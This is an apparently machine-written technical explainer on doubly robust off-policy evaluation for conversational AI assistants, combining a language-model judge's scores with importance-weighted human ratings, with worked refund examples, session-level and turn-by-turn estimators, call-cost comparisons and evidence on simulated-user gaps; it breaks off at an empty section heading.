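# Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with a language-model judge as the outcome model

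## What is estimated, and from which data

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one decision rule would perform, using records of what happened under another. It has long been used in medicine and internet advertising, where trying a new rule on people costs money or carries risk. The same problem arises with conversational assistants built on language models, where a second language model, the judge, can now be used to read a conversation and predict how a person would rate it. Doubly robust off-policy evaluation combines the judge's predictions with ratings that people have already given.

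Suppose a company has logged 10,000 sessions with its support assistant, where a session is one whole conversation with a user. The assistant ends each session by asking for a rating of one to five stars, and users have rated 2,000 of the sessions. The company has built a new version with a newer model and a rewritten system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message). It wants to know before release how customers would rate the new version.

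A policy is the rule by which an assistant produces its replies. It includes the model, the system prompt, the sampling settings (how much chance enters the choice of words) and the tools the assistant may call, so a change to one line of the system prompt already makes a new policy. The old version is the logging policy $\pi_0$, since it produced the recorded sessions. The new version is the target policy $\pi$. The human rating $Y$ of a session is the number of stars its user gives, and the company is after the policy value

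$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Y],$$

the average human rating that sessions with real users would receive if the new version did the answering. The average runs over the company's actual mix of customers, and the whole exercise supposes that this mix stays the same after release. Finally, the judge score $g(s)$ is the judge's prediction of the human rating for a session $s$.

### Why the old average is the wrong number

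Suppose every customer wants a refund, and the assistant opens by either sending a link to the help page or asking for the order number. The old version picks at random, sending the link in 80% of sessions and asking for the number in 20%. The new version reverses these percentages but is otherwise identical. Customers give an average of 3.0 stars when they get the link and 4.5 when they are asked for the number.

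The old ratings then average 0.8 × 3.0 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 3.3, while the value of the new version is 0.2 × 3.0 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 4.2. With 2,000 ratings, the company can estimate the 3.3 to within a few hundredths of a star. Another 20,000 would make that estimate more precise but would not move it toward 4.2. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) point out in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that a log contains a reward only for the action that the old rule took. The log therefore has no reward for the new rule's action in cases where the two rules differ.

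Voluntary ratings create a second gap, between the users who rate and those who don't. Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, simulated a population in which half the people respond to a question. The true mean was 210, but the respondents' mean was 200 and the nonrespondents' 220, so a larger sample of respondents only gives a more precise estimate of 200. An analyst can correct this if the probability of responding depends only on recorded information, which Kang and Schafer concede is unrealistic in many applications. For example, an angry customer may rate because of something that isn't in the transcript. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, had a mild form of the problem, since their seven users rated 80% of the assistant's turns. They estimated the probability of a rating for each turn and divided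 by it. The formulas below treat the $n$ = 2,000 rated sessions as a random sample of all sessions; where that is false, each term needs the same division.

### Reweighting the ratings

One remedy keeps the old ratings and changes how much each of them counts. The importance weight $w$ of a session is the probability of its logged replies under the target policy divided by their probability under the logging policy. In the refund example, a session that opens with the question gets 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a session that opens with the link gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The estimate is the average of the weighted ratings:

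$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i Y_i .$$

With 1,600 link sessions and 400 question sessions, this gives (1,600 × 0.25 × 3.0 + 400 × 4 × 4.5)/2,000 = 4.2, the correct value. This method is called inverse propensity scoring (IPS), where the propensity is the probability that the logging policy gave to the action it took. Horvitz and Thompson proposed the same weighting for sample surveys in 1952.

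If the company repeated the exercise many times, each time with a fresh batch of logs, the estimates would vary. Bias is the difference between their average and the true value. Variance measures how widely they scatter around that average. The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance, so either can make an estimate inaccurate.

Plain IPS is unbiased if the weights are right and the logging policy has some chance of producing every reply the target policy might produce. The second condition is called overlap. If the old version never offers to phone a customer back, the company cannot learn how customers like a phone call by reweighting its logs. The weakness of IPS is its variance. Suppose the company has only twenty rated sessions, and six of them open with the question instead of the expected four. Even if every rating equals its group's average, the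 formula gives (14 × 0.25 × 3.0 + 6 × 4 × 4.5)/20, which is 5.9 stars on a scale that ends at five.

*Comment*, a reply to Kang and Schafer by Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), reports a more extreme case from rerunning the simulation with 1,000 people at a time. In one run, the fitted model gave a person who had responded less than a 1 in 17,000 chance of responding. If the outcome had been a yes or no, coded 1 and 0, that one person could have pushed the estimated share of yeses above 17, even though a share cannot exceed 1.

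Self-normalised IPS prevents this by dividing by the sum of the weights in place of the number of sessions:

$$\hat V_{\text{SNIPS}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i Y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}.$$

The result is a true weighted average, so it always lies within the range of the observed ratings. For the unlucky twenty sessions, it is 4.3. Averaging this way introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows.

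Self-normalisation is the usual choice in practice, though probably not the best one once there is a moderate amount of data. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, compared it with an estimator that subtracts a constant $\beta$ from every rating before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

$$\hat V_{\beta} = \beta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i (Y_i - \beta).$$

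They proved that in large samples self-normalised IPS behaves like this estimator with $\beta$ set to the policy value, and that some other constant generally gives lower variance. The proof assumes bounded ratings and weights. They still regard self-normalisation as a stable default for very small samples.

### Scoring new sessions with the judge

The other remedy leaves the old ratings alone. The company generates $m$ sessions with the new version, has the judge score each of them, and takes the average:

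$$\hat V_{\text{judge}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g(\tilde s_j),$$

where $\tilde s_j$ is the $j$-th generated session. This is the judge-only estimate, which statisticians call the direct method. It needs no importance weights. As Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, note, one has to be able to sample from the new policy but need not know the probability of anything it produces.

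The company can make the variance of the judge-only estimate as low as it wants by generating more sessions, but this does not reduce the bias. Suppose the judge gives link sessions 3.2 and question sessions 4.0, because it overrates thorough help pages and underrates quick questions compared with customers. The estimate then converges to 0.2 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 4.0 = 3.84, which is 0.36 too low.

A check on the old logs could easily miss this. Over the old version's sessions, the judge averages 3.36 against a human average of 3.3, because its two errors happen to cancel in that mix of sessions. They do not cancel in the new mix. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, make the general point that the analyst fits the predictor without reference to the new policy, so it may be accurate mostly in cases that seldom arise under that policy.

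The errors can be severe with real language models. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) computed ordinary 95% confidence intervals from raw judge scores on replies to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models. In 50 repetitions, the intervals never contained the true value. GPT-5 served as the expensive rater that supplied this "true value", so the experiment measures how much one model disagrees with another. It gives no evidence that human raters would be easier to predict.

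### Combining the two

The doubly robust estimate adds a correction to the judge-only estimate. The correction is the average, over rated sessions in the logs, of the residual (the human rating minus the judge score) multiplied by the importance weight. In the refund example, the residuals are −0.2 for link sessions and +0.5 for question sessions, so the correction is 0.8 × 0.25 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.36, which raises the estimate from 3.84 to the correct 4.2. Without the weights, the correction would be −0.06 and would move the estimate further from the correct value. The method is called "doubly robust" because only the judge or the weights need to be right. If the judge is right on average for every kind of session, the residuals average to zero and errors in the weights don't bias the estimate, while if the weights are right, the correction removes the judge's bias, however large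 it is.

If the judge gave every session the same score $\beta$, the doubly robust estimator would become the one that Jeunen and Gupta studied, which reduces to plain IPS when $\beta$ is zero. The judge's role in the correction term is therefore to provide a better baseline than a constant. For the unlucky twenty sessions, where IPS gave 5.9, the doubly robust estimate is 4.4.

Dudík, Langford and Li introduced doubly robust estimation to policy evaluation in 2011, for one-shot decisions in which a system sees a context, picks an action and learns only that action's reward. They took the form of the estimator from Cassel, Särndal and Wretman (1976) and explained it with an opinion survey in which some of the people contacted never answer. One method uses age, sex and income to estimate how likely each person was to answer, then weights the answers received by the inverse of that probability.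 Another uses the same data to predict the missing answers. The doubly robust method combines the two and needs only one of the two models to be accurate.

The ratings that customers would have given the new version are missing data, and statisticians had developed doubly robust estimation for missing data well before anyone applied it to policies. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao published their estimator for incomplete data in 1994. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins noticed only in 1999 that this estimator is consistent if either the outcome model or the missingness model is correct. *Propensity weighting plus adjustment in proportional hazards model is not doubly robust* (2023) traces the name "doubly robust" to a paper by Robins from 2000.

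To test the estimator, Dudík and colleagues turned nine public classification datasets into logged decisions. They trained a classifier to serve as the new policy, revealed the outcome of one randomly chosen label per example, and repeated this 500 times for each dataset. IPS and the doubly robust estimate were both unbiased, but the doubly robust estimate varied less. The direct method, which used a poorly fitting linear model, had a much larger bias. The test conditions were favorable because the logging probabilities were known exactly and there were only 4 to 26 possible actions, whereas an assistant writing a paragraph has vastly more.

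The guarantee also does not cover the situation most teams will be in, where the judge and the weights are both somewhat wrong. Kang and Schafer built such an example, and none of the doubly robust methods they tried beat plain regression-based prediction of the missing values. They concluded that "two wrong models are not better than one", at least in some settings. Robins and colleagues objected that the example had extremely variable weights, and showed that the ranking reversed when the observed and missing halves of the simulated outcomes were swapped. But Robins and colleagues agreed that no single estimate is adequate under such weights. The same problem can arise with conversations, where weights vary a great deal unless the two policies are close.

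### What is different about language models

The classical theory assumes that the analyst has historical data and, in the words of Dudík and colleagues, "no ability to gather new data". A hospital, for example, can't try an untested treatment rule on patients just to see which treatments it picks and how well they work. But the support company can run the new version on all 10,000 first messages overnight and read its replies.

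Landesberg and Narayan make this the starting point of their framework: generating text is cheap, and trustworthy grades for it are expensive. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, set up their data the same way, with a small set of human-rated replies from an old model and a larger set of unrated replies from a new one. Both papers deal with a single reply to a single prompt. For whole sessions the company's position looks like this:

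| | Old version, from the logs | New version, before release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User's first message | recorded | reusable from the logs |
| Assistant's replies | recorded | cheap to generate |
| User's later messages | recorded | missing |
| Judge score | available | available once there is a session to score |
| Human rating | on 2,000 of 10,000 sessions | missing |

Sessions, in the third row, differ from single replies because the new version needs the customer's response to its first reply before it can produce a second. If the old version sent a link and the new one asks for an order number, the log contains the customer's reaction to the link but not how they would have answered the question. A user simulator, a model that writes the user's side of the conversation, can supply the missing response, but it introduces its own errors. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy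 Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) relies entirely on simulation, training a model of the environment on logs and letting the new policy act inside it, without importance weights.

Ozolcer and Bae instead narrowed the question, using a log of 350 turns from 23 sessions between a health coach and real users. They kept the text generator fixed and compared only rules for two choices at each turn: which tool to call, if any, and whether to answer concisely or in detail. With so few options, the weights stay manageable, and the log already contains the context for each turn, so they could compute self-normalised and doubly robust estimates without inventing any user messages. But these estimates are of the value per turn, given the conversation so far, and they explicitly do not claim an unbiased estimate of long-run value. A policy that changes the third turn also changes what the user says in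 the fourth, and the support company needs an estimate that includes this effect.

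## Writing the estimator for whole sessions

In the refund example, the two versions differed only in how they opened, so each session's weight came from a single choice. A real session has several replies, with customer messages in between. Its weight is the product of one ratio per reply. The probabilities of the customer's messages cancel because neither version controls them.

### The weight of a session

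Let $u_1$ be the user's first message, $a_1$ the assistant's first reply, $u_2$ the user's next message, and so on up to the last reply $a_T$. Let $h_t = (u_1, a_1, \dots, u_t)$ be the transcript at the moment when the assistant writes reply $t$. It helps to count the user's decision to leave as one more user turn, $u_{T+1}$, because the formula then covers sessions of different lengths. The probability that policy $\pi$ and real users together produce the session $s$ is

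$$P_\pi(s) = p(u_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,p(u_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t),$$

where $p$ describes the users. The logging policy gives the same expression with $\pi_0$ in place of $\pi$. When one is divided by the other, every factor $p$ cancels, which leaves

$$w(s)=\frac{P_\pi(s)}{P_{\pi_0}(s)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t,\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid h_t)}.$$

In *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas and Brunskill (2016) give the same factorisation for any system that acts in steps and credit the cancellation to work from 2000.

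Suppose the old version asks for the order number with probability 0.2, the customer supplies it with probability 0.7, and the old version then approves the refund with probability 0.5. The new version gives the same two replies with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6. Given the first message, this session has probability 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.07 under the old version and 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336 under the new one, so its weight is 0.336 / 0.07 = 4.8. Multiplying the two reply ratios, 4 × 1.2, gives the same weight without using the 0.7, which the company has no good way of knowing.

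The cancellation assumes that customers respond to a given transcript in the same way whichever version produced it. This would fail if, for example, the new version also replied much faster, because customers would then be reacting to something outside the transcript. Customers' hidden traits are less of a problem. An impatient customer is more likely to leave at every turn, but if both versions can detect the impatience only through the messages, it enters $p$ identically under both and still cancels. However, if the old version had access to information that the log omits, such as the customer's purchase history, its reply probabilities depend on that information, and $h_t$ has to include it.

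### One decision

The effect of the weights on the estimate is easiest to see with a single choice, such as whether the assistant asks a clarifying question or answers at once. In this example, ratings run from 0 (one star) to 1 (five stars).

| | Clarify | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability under the logging policy | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Probability under the target policy | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Importance weight | 4 | 0.25 |
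| Mean human rating | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Judge score | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The policy value is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66. The judge overrates both kinds of session, so the judge-only estimate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. The residuals are −0.2 and −0.1. The correction term weights the residuals and averages them over the logs, which gives 0.2 × 4 × (−0.2) + 0.8 × 0.25 × (−0.1) = −0.18. The doubly robust estimate is 0.84 − 0.18 = 0.66, which equals the policy value.

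This isn't luck. For any function $f$ of a session, weighting the logs turns an average over the old version's sessions into an average over the new version's:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w(s)f(s)]=\sum_s P_{\pi_0}(s)\frac{P_\pi(s)}{P_{\pi_0}(s)}f(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(s)].$$

The same identity holds with the rating inside the expectation, provided that users rate a given session the same way under both versions. The correction term therefore has expected value $\mathbb{E}_\pi[Y-g]$. Adding the judge-only estimate, which has expected value $\mathbb{E}_\pi[g]$, gives $\mathbb{E}_\pi[Y]$ whatever the judge predicts. This is one half of double robustness. For the other half, let $m(s)$ be the mean rating users would give session $s$. If $g(s)=m(s)$ for every $s$, the correction has expected value zero under any weights, and the judge-only estimate already has the correct expected value.

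Both halves assume the judge is fixed before anyone looks at the ratings used in the correction term. If the company tunes the judge on some of its 2,000 rated sessions, it has to compute the residuals on different sessions.

Dudík and colleagues compute the judge-only part by averaging the predictions over all possible actions. Sampling replies from the new policy, as Xiang and colleagues do, gives the same expected value.

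### Weight error times judge error

If the company mistakenly uses a weight of 2 instead of 4 for clarifying sessions, the correction shrinks to 0.2 × 2 × (−0.2) − 0.02 = −0.10. The estimate is then 0.74, which is too high by 0.08, or about a third of a star.

Let $\hat w$ be the weight that the company uses. Its correction term has the expected value $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\hat w\,(Y-g)]$, which equals $\mathbb{E}_\pi[(\hat w/w)(Y-g)]$ by the identity above. Adding $\mathbb{E}_\pi[g]$ and subtracting the true value $\mathbb{E}_\pi[Y]$ leaves

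$$\text{bias}=\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\left(1-\frac{\hat w(s)}{w(s)}\right)\bigl(g(s)-m(s)\bigr)\right].$$

Each session contributes to the bias the relative error of its weight multiplied by the error of its judge score. In the example, only clarifying sessions contribute, because the other weight is exact, so the bias is 0.8 × (1 − 2/4) × 0.2 = 0.08. Dudík and colleagues prove this formula for one-shot decisions, and it also covers using the judge alone or reweighting alone. Setting every weight to zero leaves only the judge, and the bias is its full average error, 0.18. Setting every judge score to zero gives plain IPS, whose estimate with the halved weight is 0.38, which is 0.28 too low. The combination's error of 0.08 is the smallest of the three in this example.

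The slogan "one of the two must be right" is somewhat stricter than the formula, which only requires the judge or the weight to be right for each session. For example, the estimate is unbiased if the judge is right about clarifying sessions and the weights are right for all the others. Moderate errors also shrink when multiplied. If every weight is within 10% of its true value and the judge is off by 0.1 on average over the new version's sessions, the bias is at most 0.01.

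But large errors in the weights can make the corrected estimate worse than the uncorrected one. If the company used a weight of 12 instead of 4, the estimate would fall to 0.34, which is further from 0.66 than the uncorrected 0.84. If the judge errs in one direction, this happens once the weights are typically more than twice their correct size. Weights that are too small only leave part of the judge's error uncorrected.

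Leaving out the weights, which spoiled the correction in the refund example, gives every session a weight of 1. Prediction-powered inference, a 2023 method that corrects many machine predictions with a few human labels, also gives every case a weight of 1 because it assumes that labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same source. Xiang and colleagues point out that when the policy changes, the method is unbiased only if the judge's average error is the same for both policies.

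### The session-level form

With several turns, the most direct approach is to treat the whole session as one big action. The company lets the new version talk to a user simulator, has the judge score the $m$ finished sessions, and corrects with whole-session weights on the $n$ rated sessions from the logs:

$$\hat V_{\text{session}}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m g(\tilde s_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(s_i)\bigl(Y_i-g(s_i)\bigr).$$

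This has the same form as the one-decision estimator, and the judge only has to read complete sessions. But the proof above needs $\mathbb{E}_\pi[g]$ to mean the same thing in both places, and here it doesn't, because the sessions $\tilde s_j$ contain simulated users while the sessions $s_i$ contain real ones.

### The turn-by-turn form

*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) applies the one-decision estimator to each turn, so it needs a prediction at every turn. Let $q(h_t,a_t)$ be the predicted final rating of a session that has reached transcript $h_t$ and reply $a_t$, if the new version writes all later replies. Let $v(h_t)$ be the average of $q(h_t,a)$ over the replies $a$ that the new version might write at that point.

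The calculation starts from the end of a logged session and works backwards. Set $D_{T+1}=Y$, and for $t=T,\dots,1$ compute

$$D_t=v(h_t)+\rho_t\bigl(D_{t+1}-q(h_t,a_t)\bigr).$$

The estimate is the average of $D_1$ over the logged sessions. Jiang and Li's recursion allows a reward after every step and a discount on later rewards. The recursion here is the same, but with a single reward, the rating, at the end of the session.

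It is unbiased for any $q$. Given $h_t$, the old version picks reply $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a\mid h_t)$, so the expected value of $\rho_t\,q(h_t,a_t)$ is

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid h_t)\frac{\pi(a\mid h_t)}{\pi_0(a\mid h_t)}\,q(h_t,a)=v(h_t).$$

The two predictions in the recursion cancel on average at every turn, leaving the expected value of the weighted rating, $\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_T\,Y$, which is the policy value.

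Jiang and Li assumed that every sequence has the same known length, which conversations don't. Thomas and Brunskill removed this assumption and wrote the estimator without the recursion. Let $w_{1:t}=\rho_1\cdots\rho_t$ be the weight up to turn $t$, and let $v(h_{T+1})=g(s)$, since the judge can score the complete session once the user has left. For a single rating at the end, their formula then rearranges to

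$$D_1=v(h_1)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_{1:t}\bigl(v(h_{t+1})-q(h_t,a_t)\bigr)+w(s)\bigl(Y-g(s)\bigr).$$

The last term is the correction from the session-level form. The middle sum is new. Each of its terms compares the predictions just before and just after the user's message, so it measures how much a real user's response changed the expected rating. If $q$ correctly accounts for how users respond, these changes average to zero.

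### Which errors each form removes

Neither paper compares the two forms for conversations. The comparison below is a derivation from the formulas above and not a published result.

Suppose that the weights are exact. Let $J_{\text{sim}}$ be the new version's mean judge score with simulated users and $J_{\text{real}}$ its mean judge score with real ones. The session-level form has the expected value

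$$J_{\text{sim}}+\mathbb{E}_\pi[Y-g]=J_{\text{sim}}+V(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}.$$

This estimator's bias is $J_{\text{sim}}-J_{\text{real}}$. The simulator's full error remains after the judge's error is removed, and collecting more ratings or simulating more sessions will not reduce it.

In the turn-by-turn form, let $q$ come from the same simulator and judge, so that $v(h_1)$ averages to $J_{\text{sim}}$. By the cancellation in the previous proof, $w_{1:t}\,q(h_t,a_t)$ has the same expected value as $w_{1:t-1}\,v(h_t)$. Neighbouring terms of the middle sum therefore cancel in expectation, leaving only the weighted judge scores of the complete logged sessions, which average to $J_{\text{real}}$, minus the starting value $J_{\text{sim}}$. This difference, $J_{\text{real}}-J_{\text{sim}}$, is exactly the correction that the session-level form lacks.

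To see where this correction comes from, suppose the new version always asks for the order number and the old version asked half the time. Sessions with the question then have weight 2, and the rest have weight 0. After the question, the two versions behave identically. Simulated customers supply the number 90% of the time, but real customers only 70%. The judge scores a session 0.82 if the customer supplies the number and 0.42 otherwise, while customers' own ratings average 0.74 and 0.34. The mean judge score is therefore 0.78 with simulated customers and 0.70 with real ones, and the true mean rating is 0.62.

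After the question, the prediction $q$ is 0.78. Of the real customers, 70% answer, which raises $q$ by 0.04 to 0.82, and 30% don't, which lowers it by 0.36 to 0.42. The average change is 0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.36 = −0.08. Half of the logged sessions contain the question and each of these has weight 2, so the middle sum contributes −0.08.

| | Session-level form | Turn-by-turn form |
| --- | --- | --- |
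| Mean judge score with simulated users | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Correction from real users' messages | none | −0.08 |
| Correction from real users' ratings | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Estimate (true value 0.62) | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Only the last correction, which uses the residuals, needs ratings. If the 2,000 rated sessions are a random sample of the 10,000 logged ones, the company can compute that correction on the rated sessions and the correction for users' messages on all 10,000.

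With inexact weights, the session-level form has two sources of bias that add up: the simulator's error, and the product of weight error and judge error. It is unbiased if the simulator is right and either the judge or the weights are right, which is less than the name "doubly robust" suggests. For the turn-by-turn form, applying the one-decision argument at each turn gives

$$\text{bias}=\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_1\cdots r_{t-1}\,(1-r_t)\bigl(q(h_t,a_t)-Q(h_t,a_t)\bigr)\right],$$

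where $r_t$ is the ratio that the company uses for reply $t$ divided by the correct one, and $Q$ is the true expected final rating. Errors of the simulator and the judge both enter through $q$, and a weight error multiplies both of them. If the company used weight 1 instead of 2 in the example, each correction would halve. The turn-by-turn estimate would be 0.70 and the session-level estimate 0.74.

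### When the session-level form may still be preferable

Jiang and Li studied a close relative of the session-level form. Their DR-v2 also subtracts a prediction for the next state, and it is unbiased if the analyst knows the true probability of that state. Since nobody knows that probability, they suggest using the model's probabilities where one is confident in them, which generally lowers the variance but introduces some bias. If the rating comes only at the end, this simplified DR-v2 reduces algebraically to the session-level form, because each prediction for the next transcript cancels and leaves one whole-session residual.

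Their bound on the bias therefore applies here. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest distance, over all transcripts and replies, between the simulator's distribution of the next user message and the real one, where distance means the sum of the absolute differences in probability. On a rating scale from 0 to 1, the bias is at most $\epsilon$ times the number of replies. In the order-number example, $\epsilon$ is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so with two replies the bound is 0.8, ten times the actual error. The bound is close to useless for free text, because the two distributions can be almost as far apart as possible when the simulator just words things differently, even if the wording doesn't affect any rating.

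Jiang and Li tested DR-v2 on fundraising emails from a 1998 data-mining competition, with 22 steps per donor and 12 possible actions. It was the most accurate estimator in every setting they tried, but they had chosen a case that suits it. The "real" donors came from a simulator fitted to the data. The evaluator's model of how donors change from step to step was of the same kind, so it was almost perfect, while the evaluator's model of donations was poor. A company with similarly accurate simulated users and a similarly poor judge would have reason to use the session-level form. There is little evidence on whether simulated users can be that accurate. *SimulatorArena* (2025) reported that no benchmark systematically tested whether they are good proxies for people.

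If we lack such confidence in the simulator, the turn-by-turn form is hard to improve on in principle. Jiang and Li proved that when the state is the entire history and the only reward comes at the end, as in a rated conversation, no unbiased estimator can have lower variance than theirs does with perfect predictions. Real predictions are imperfect, so the theorem doesn't establish how well the method works with an actual judge.

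### Predicting a rating from half a conversation

The drawback of the turn-by-turn form is that it needs $q$, which requires the judge to predict how a session will end after reading only part of it. This is a different task from grading a finished transcript.

One way to estimate $q$ is to have the judge predict the rating directly from a partial session. If the company trains the judge on partial sessions from the logs and the ratings that followed, its predictions will reflect how the old version finishes sessions, whereas $q$ should describe the new version. The other way is to have the new version and the user simulator finish the conversation several times, and average the judge's scores. Errors in $q$ from either method don't bias the final estimate if the weights are exact, but they still raise its variance.

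The closest evidence on real ratings comes from *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), which used the 909 conversations in *SimulatorArena*. In these conversations, people worked with an assistant on maths tutoring or on writing a document, then rated the whole conversation. A simulator read the conversation so far after each assistant turn and produced a rating. At every model size tested, the average of these ratings correlated better with the human rating when the simulator had been trained by the paper's method than when it was an ordinary prompted model. This result is encouraging but indirect, because the average includes ratings from late turns, when most of the conversation is already visible. It therefore provides little evidence about the accuracy of a prediction made after the first reply. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the predictions are too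 high or too low overall.

The value $v(h_t)$ must be the average of the same $q$ over the new version's replies. Sampling a handful of replies from the new version and averaging their $q$ adds no bias, since the sampling error averages to zero. Asking the judge for $v(h_t)$ directly, from the transcript before the reply, would take fewer calls, but the predictions $q$ and $v$ would no longer cancel, and the difference between them would become a bias that correct weights don't remove.

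Each term in the middle sum is weighted by the product of all ratios up to its own turn. Using $\rho_t$ alone would ignore how the conversation got to turn $t$, and would give only the narrower per-turn value that Ozolcer and Bae estimated. Including the ratios of later turns would still be correct on average but would add variance, because those ratios average to one given everything before them. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding results in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* for training a language model on text from an earlier version of itself. Their theorem concerns updates to a model's parameters, but the argument for dropping later ratios holds for any quantity already determined at turn $t$. The rating is determined only at the end, so the residual $Y-g(s)$ keeps the weight of the whole session in both forms.

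### The cost in model calls

Suppose every session has five replies and the company simulates 10,000 sessions for the session-level form. Each simulated session takes five calls to the new version, five to the user simulator (the last of which ends the session) and one to the judge. The logged sessions need another 2,000 judge calls, bringing the total to 112,000 calls.

For the turn-by-turn form, suppose the company uses only the 2,000 rated sessions and samples five replies from the new version at each turn. If the judge reads partial sessions directly, each turn takes five calls to generate the replies and six to score them and the logged reply. That makes 55 calls per session and 110,000 in all, about the same as before. This variant needs no user simulator, because every user message comes from the logs.

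Finishing the conversations by simulation takes more calls. Completing a session takes ten calls after the first reply, eight after the second, and so on down to two, so one continuation from each turn takes 30 calls in total. The company needs six such sets of continuations per logged session, plus 25 calls to generate the sampled replies.

| | Calls per session | Total, 5 replies | Total, 20 replies |
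| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Session-level | 2T + 1 | 112,000 | 412,000 |
| Turn-by-turn, judge reads partial sessions | 11T | 110,000 | 440,000 |
| Turn-by-turn, one simulated continuation per reply | 6T(T + 1) + 5T | 410,000 | 5,240,000 |

One continuation per reply gives a noisy $q$. Jiang and Li sampled five possible next states for each state and action in the email experiment and found that enough, but their data described each donor with only five whole numbers. With five continuations per reply, simulated continuation would take a total of 1.85 million calls for sessions with five replies and about 25 million for sessions with twenty. These totals exclude the calls that compute the weights, which both forms need.

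## Generating the sessions that never took place

The session-level form starts from the judge's average score on the new version's sessions. These sessions don't exist before release, so the company has to generate them. It can replay customers' logged messages to the new version, have the new version write a single reply at one point in a logged session, or run whole sessions between the new version and a user simulator.

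### Replaying the customer's messages

Replay is the cheapest method. The company sends the new version the logged customer messages one at a time, in their original order, and records each reply. Suppose a customer wrote, "I'd like a refund for my kettle." The old version sent a link to the help page, and the customer answered, "That page won't load on my phone." In the replay, the new version asks for the order number, and the next message it receives is the complaint about a page it never mentioned. It may apologise for a link it didn't send or ask which page the customer means, and the judge then scores a conversation that no real customer would have had.

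The error can also favour the new version. If the old version asked for the order number and the new one sends a link, the logged customer supplies the number anyway, so the new version gets information it did not ask for. A replayed session also lasts as long as the old one, so a version that settles the refund in its first reply still has to answer three more complaints.

Replay assumes that the customer's next message doesn't depend on what the assistant just wrote. This is nearly true when someone pastes in five paragraphs, one after another, for translation, but it is false for most support sessions. Importance weights can't fix this problem, because they correct for how often a real transcript occurs, and replay produces transcripts that would hardly ever occur.

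### Writing one reply at a logged point

To avoid mismatched messages, the company can cut a logged session just before one of the assistant's replies and have the new version write only that reply. Everything before the cut is real. The judge then predicts the final rating, as the turn-by-turn form requires.

Without weights, the average of these predictions is a per-turn value like the one Ozolcer and Bae estimated, and it can overstate the new version's quality. Suppose the old version's links leave many customers annoyed by the third turn. A new version that calms people well would score highly on those turns, even though few customers would have needed calming if it had handled the session from the start. The weights in the turn-by-turn form correct for this.

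### How simulated users differ from real ones

A user simulator makes it possible to generate complete sessions, but it has to give the right probabilities for the customer's next message after anything the new version might write. The session-level form leaves the simulator's error in the estimate.

The best measurements come from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an assistant for an airline or a shop has to make the right changes to a database while following company rules. Normally a language model plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer instead, on the same 165 tasks and with the same assistant. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, and as often as 77.8% of the time with some of them. Simulated customers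 gave more information up front and complained less. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% for people.

Newer models don't seem to have closed the gap. In *MIMESIS* (2026), Phan, Huynh and colleagues report success rates of 82.4% to 84.4% when three frontier models played the customer, again compared with 63.6% for people. They describe the assistant as GPT-5.5, but Zhou and colleagues report the same human figure for GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap comes from a better assistant. Simulators trained to imitate users came within 10.3 points of the human figure.

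These success rates come from an automatic check of the database, so they don't convert directly into ratings. People judged 70.6% of the sessions that failed the check to be successful.

A small average error can also hide large errors that cancel. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 τ-bench tasks so that the assistant's success rates with simulated customers were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%. With participants from the United States, its average was 45.2%, about 5 points lower. But on the tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and where the simulated rate was 60%, the human rate was 39.0%. Some of this is regression to the mean, because the tasks were grouped using the same five runs per task that produced the simulated rates. A simulator's accuracy also depends on who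 the customers are. The average absolute gap between simulated and human success rates was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

### Customers who leave

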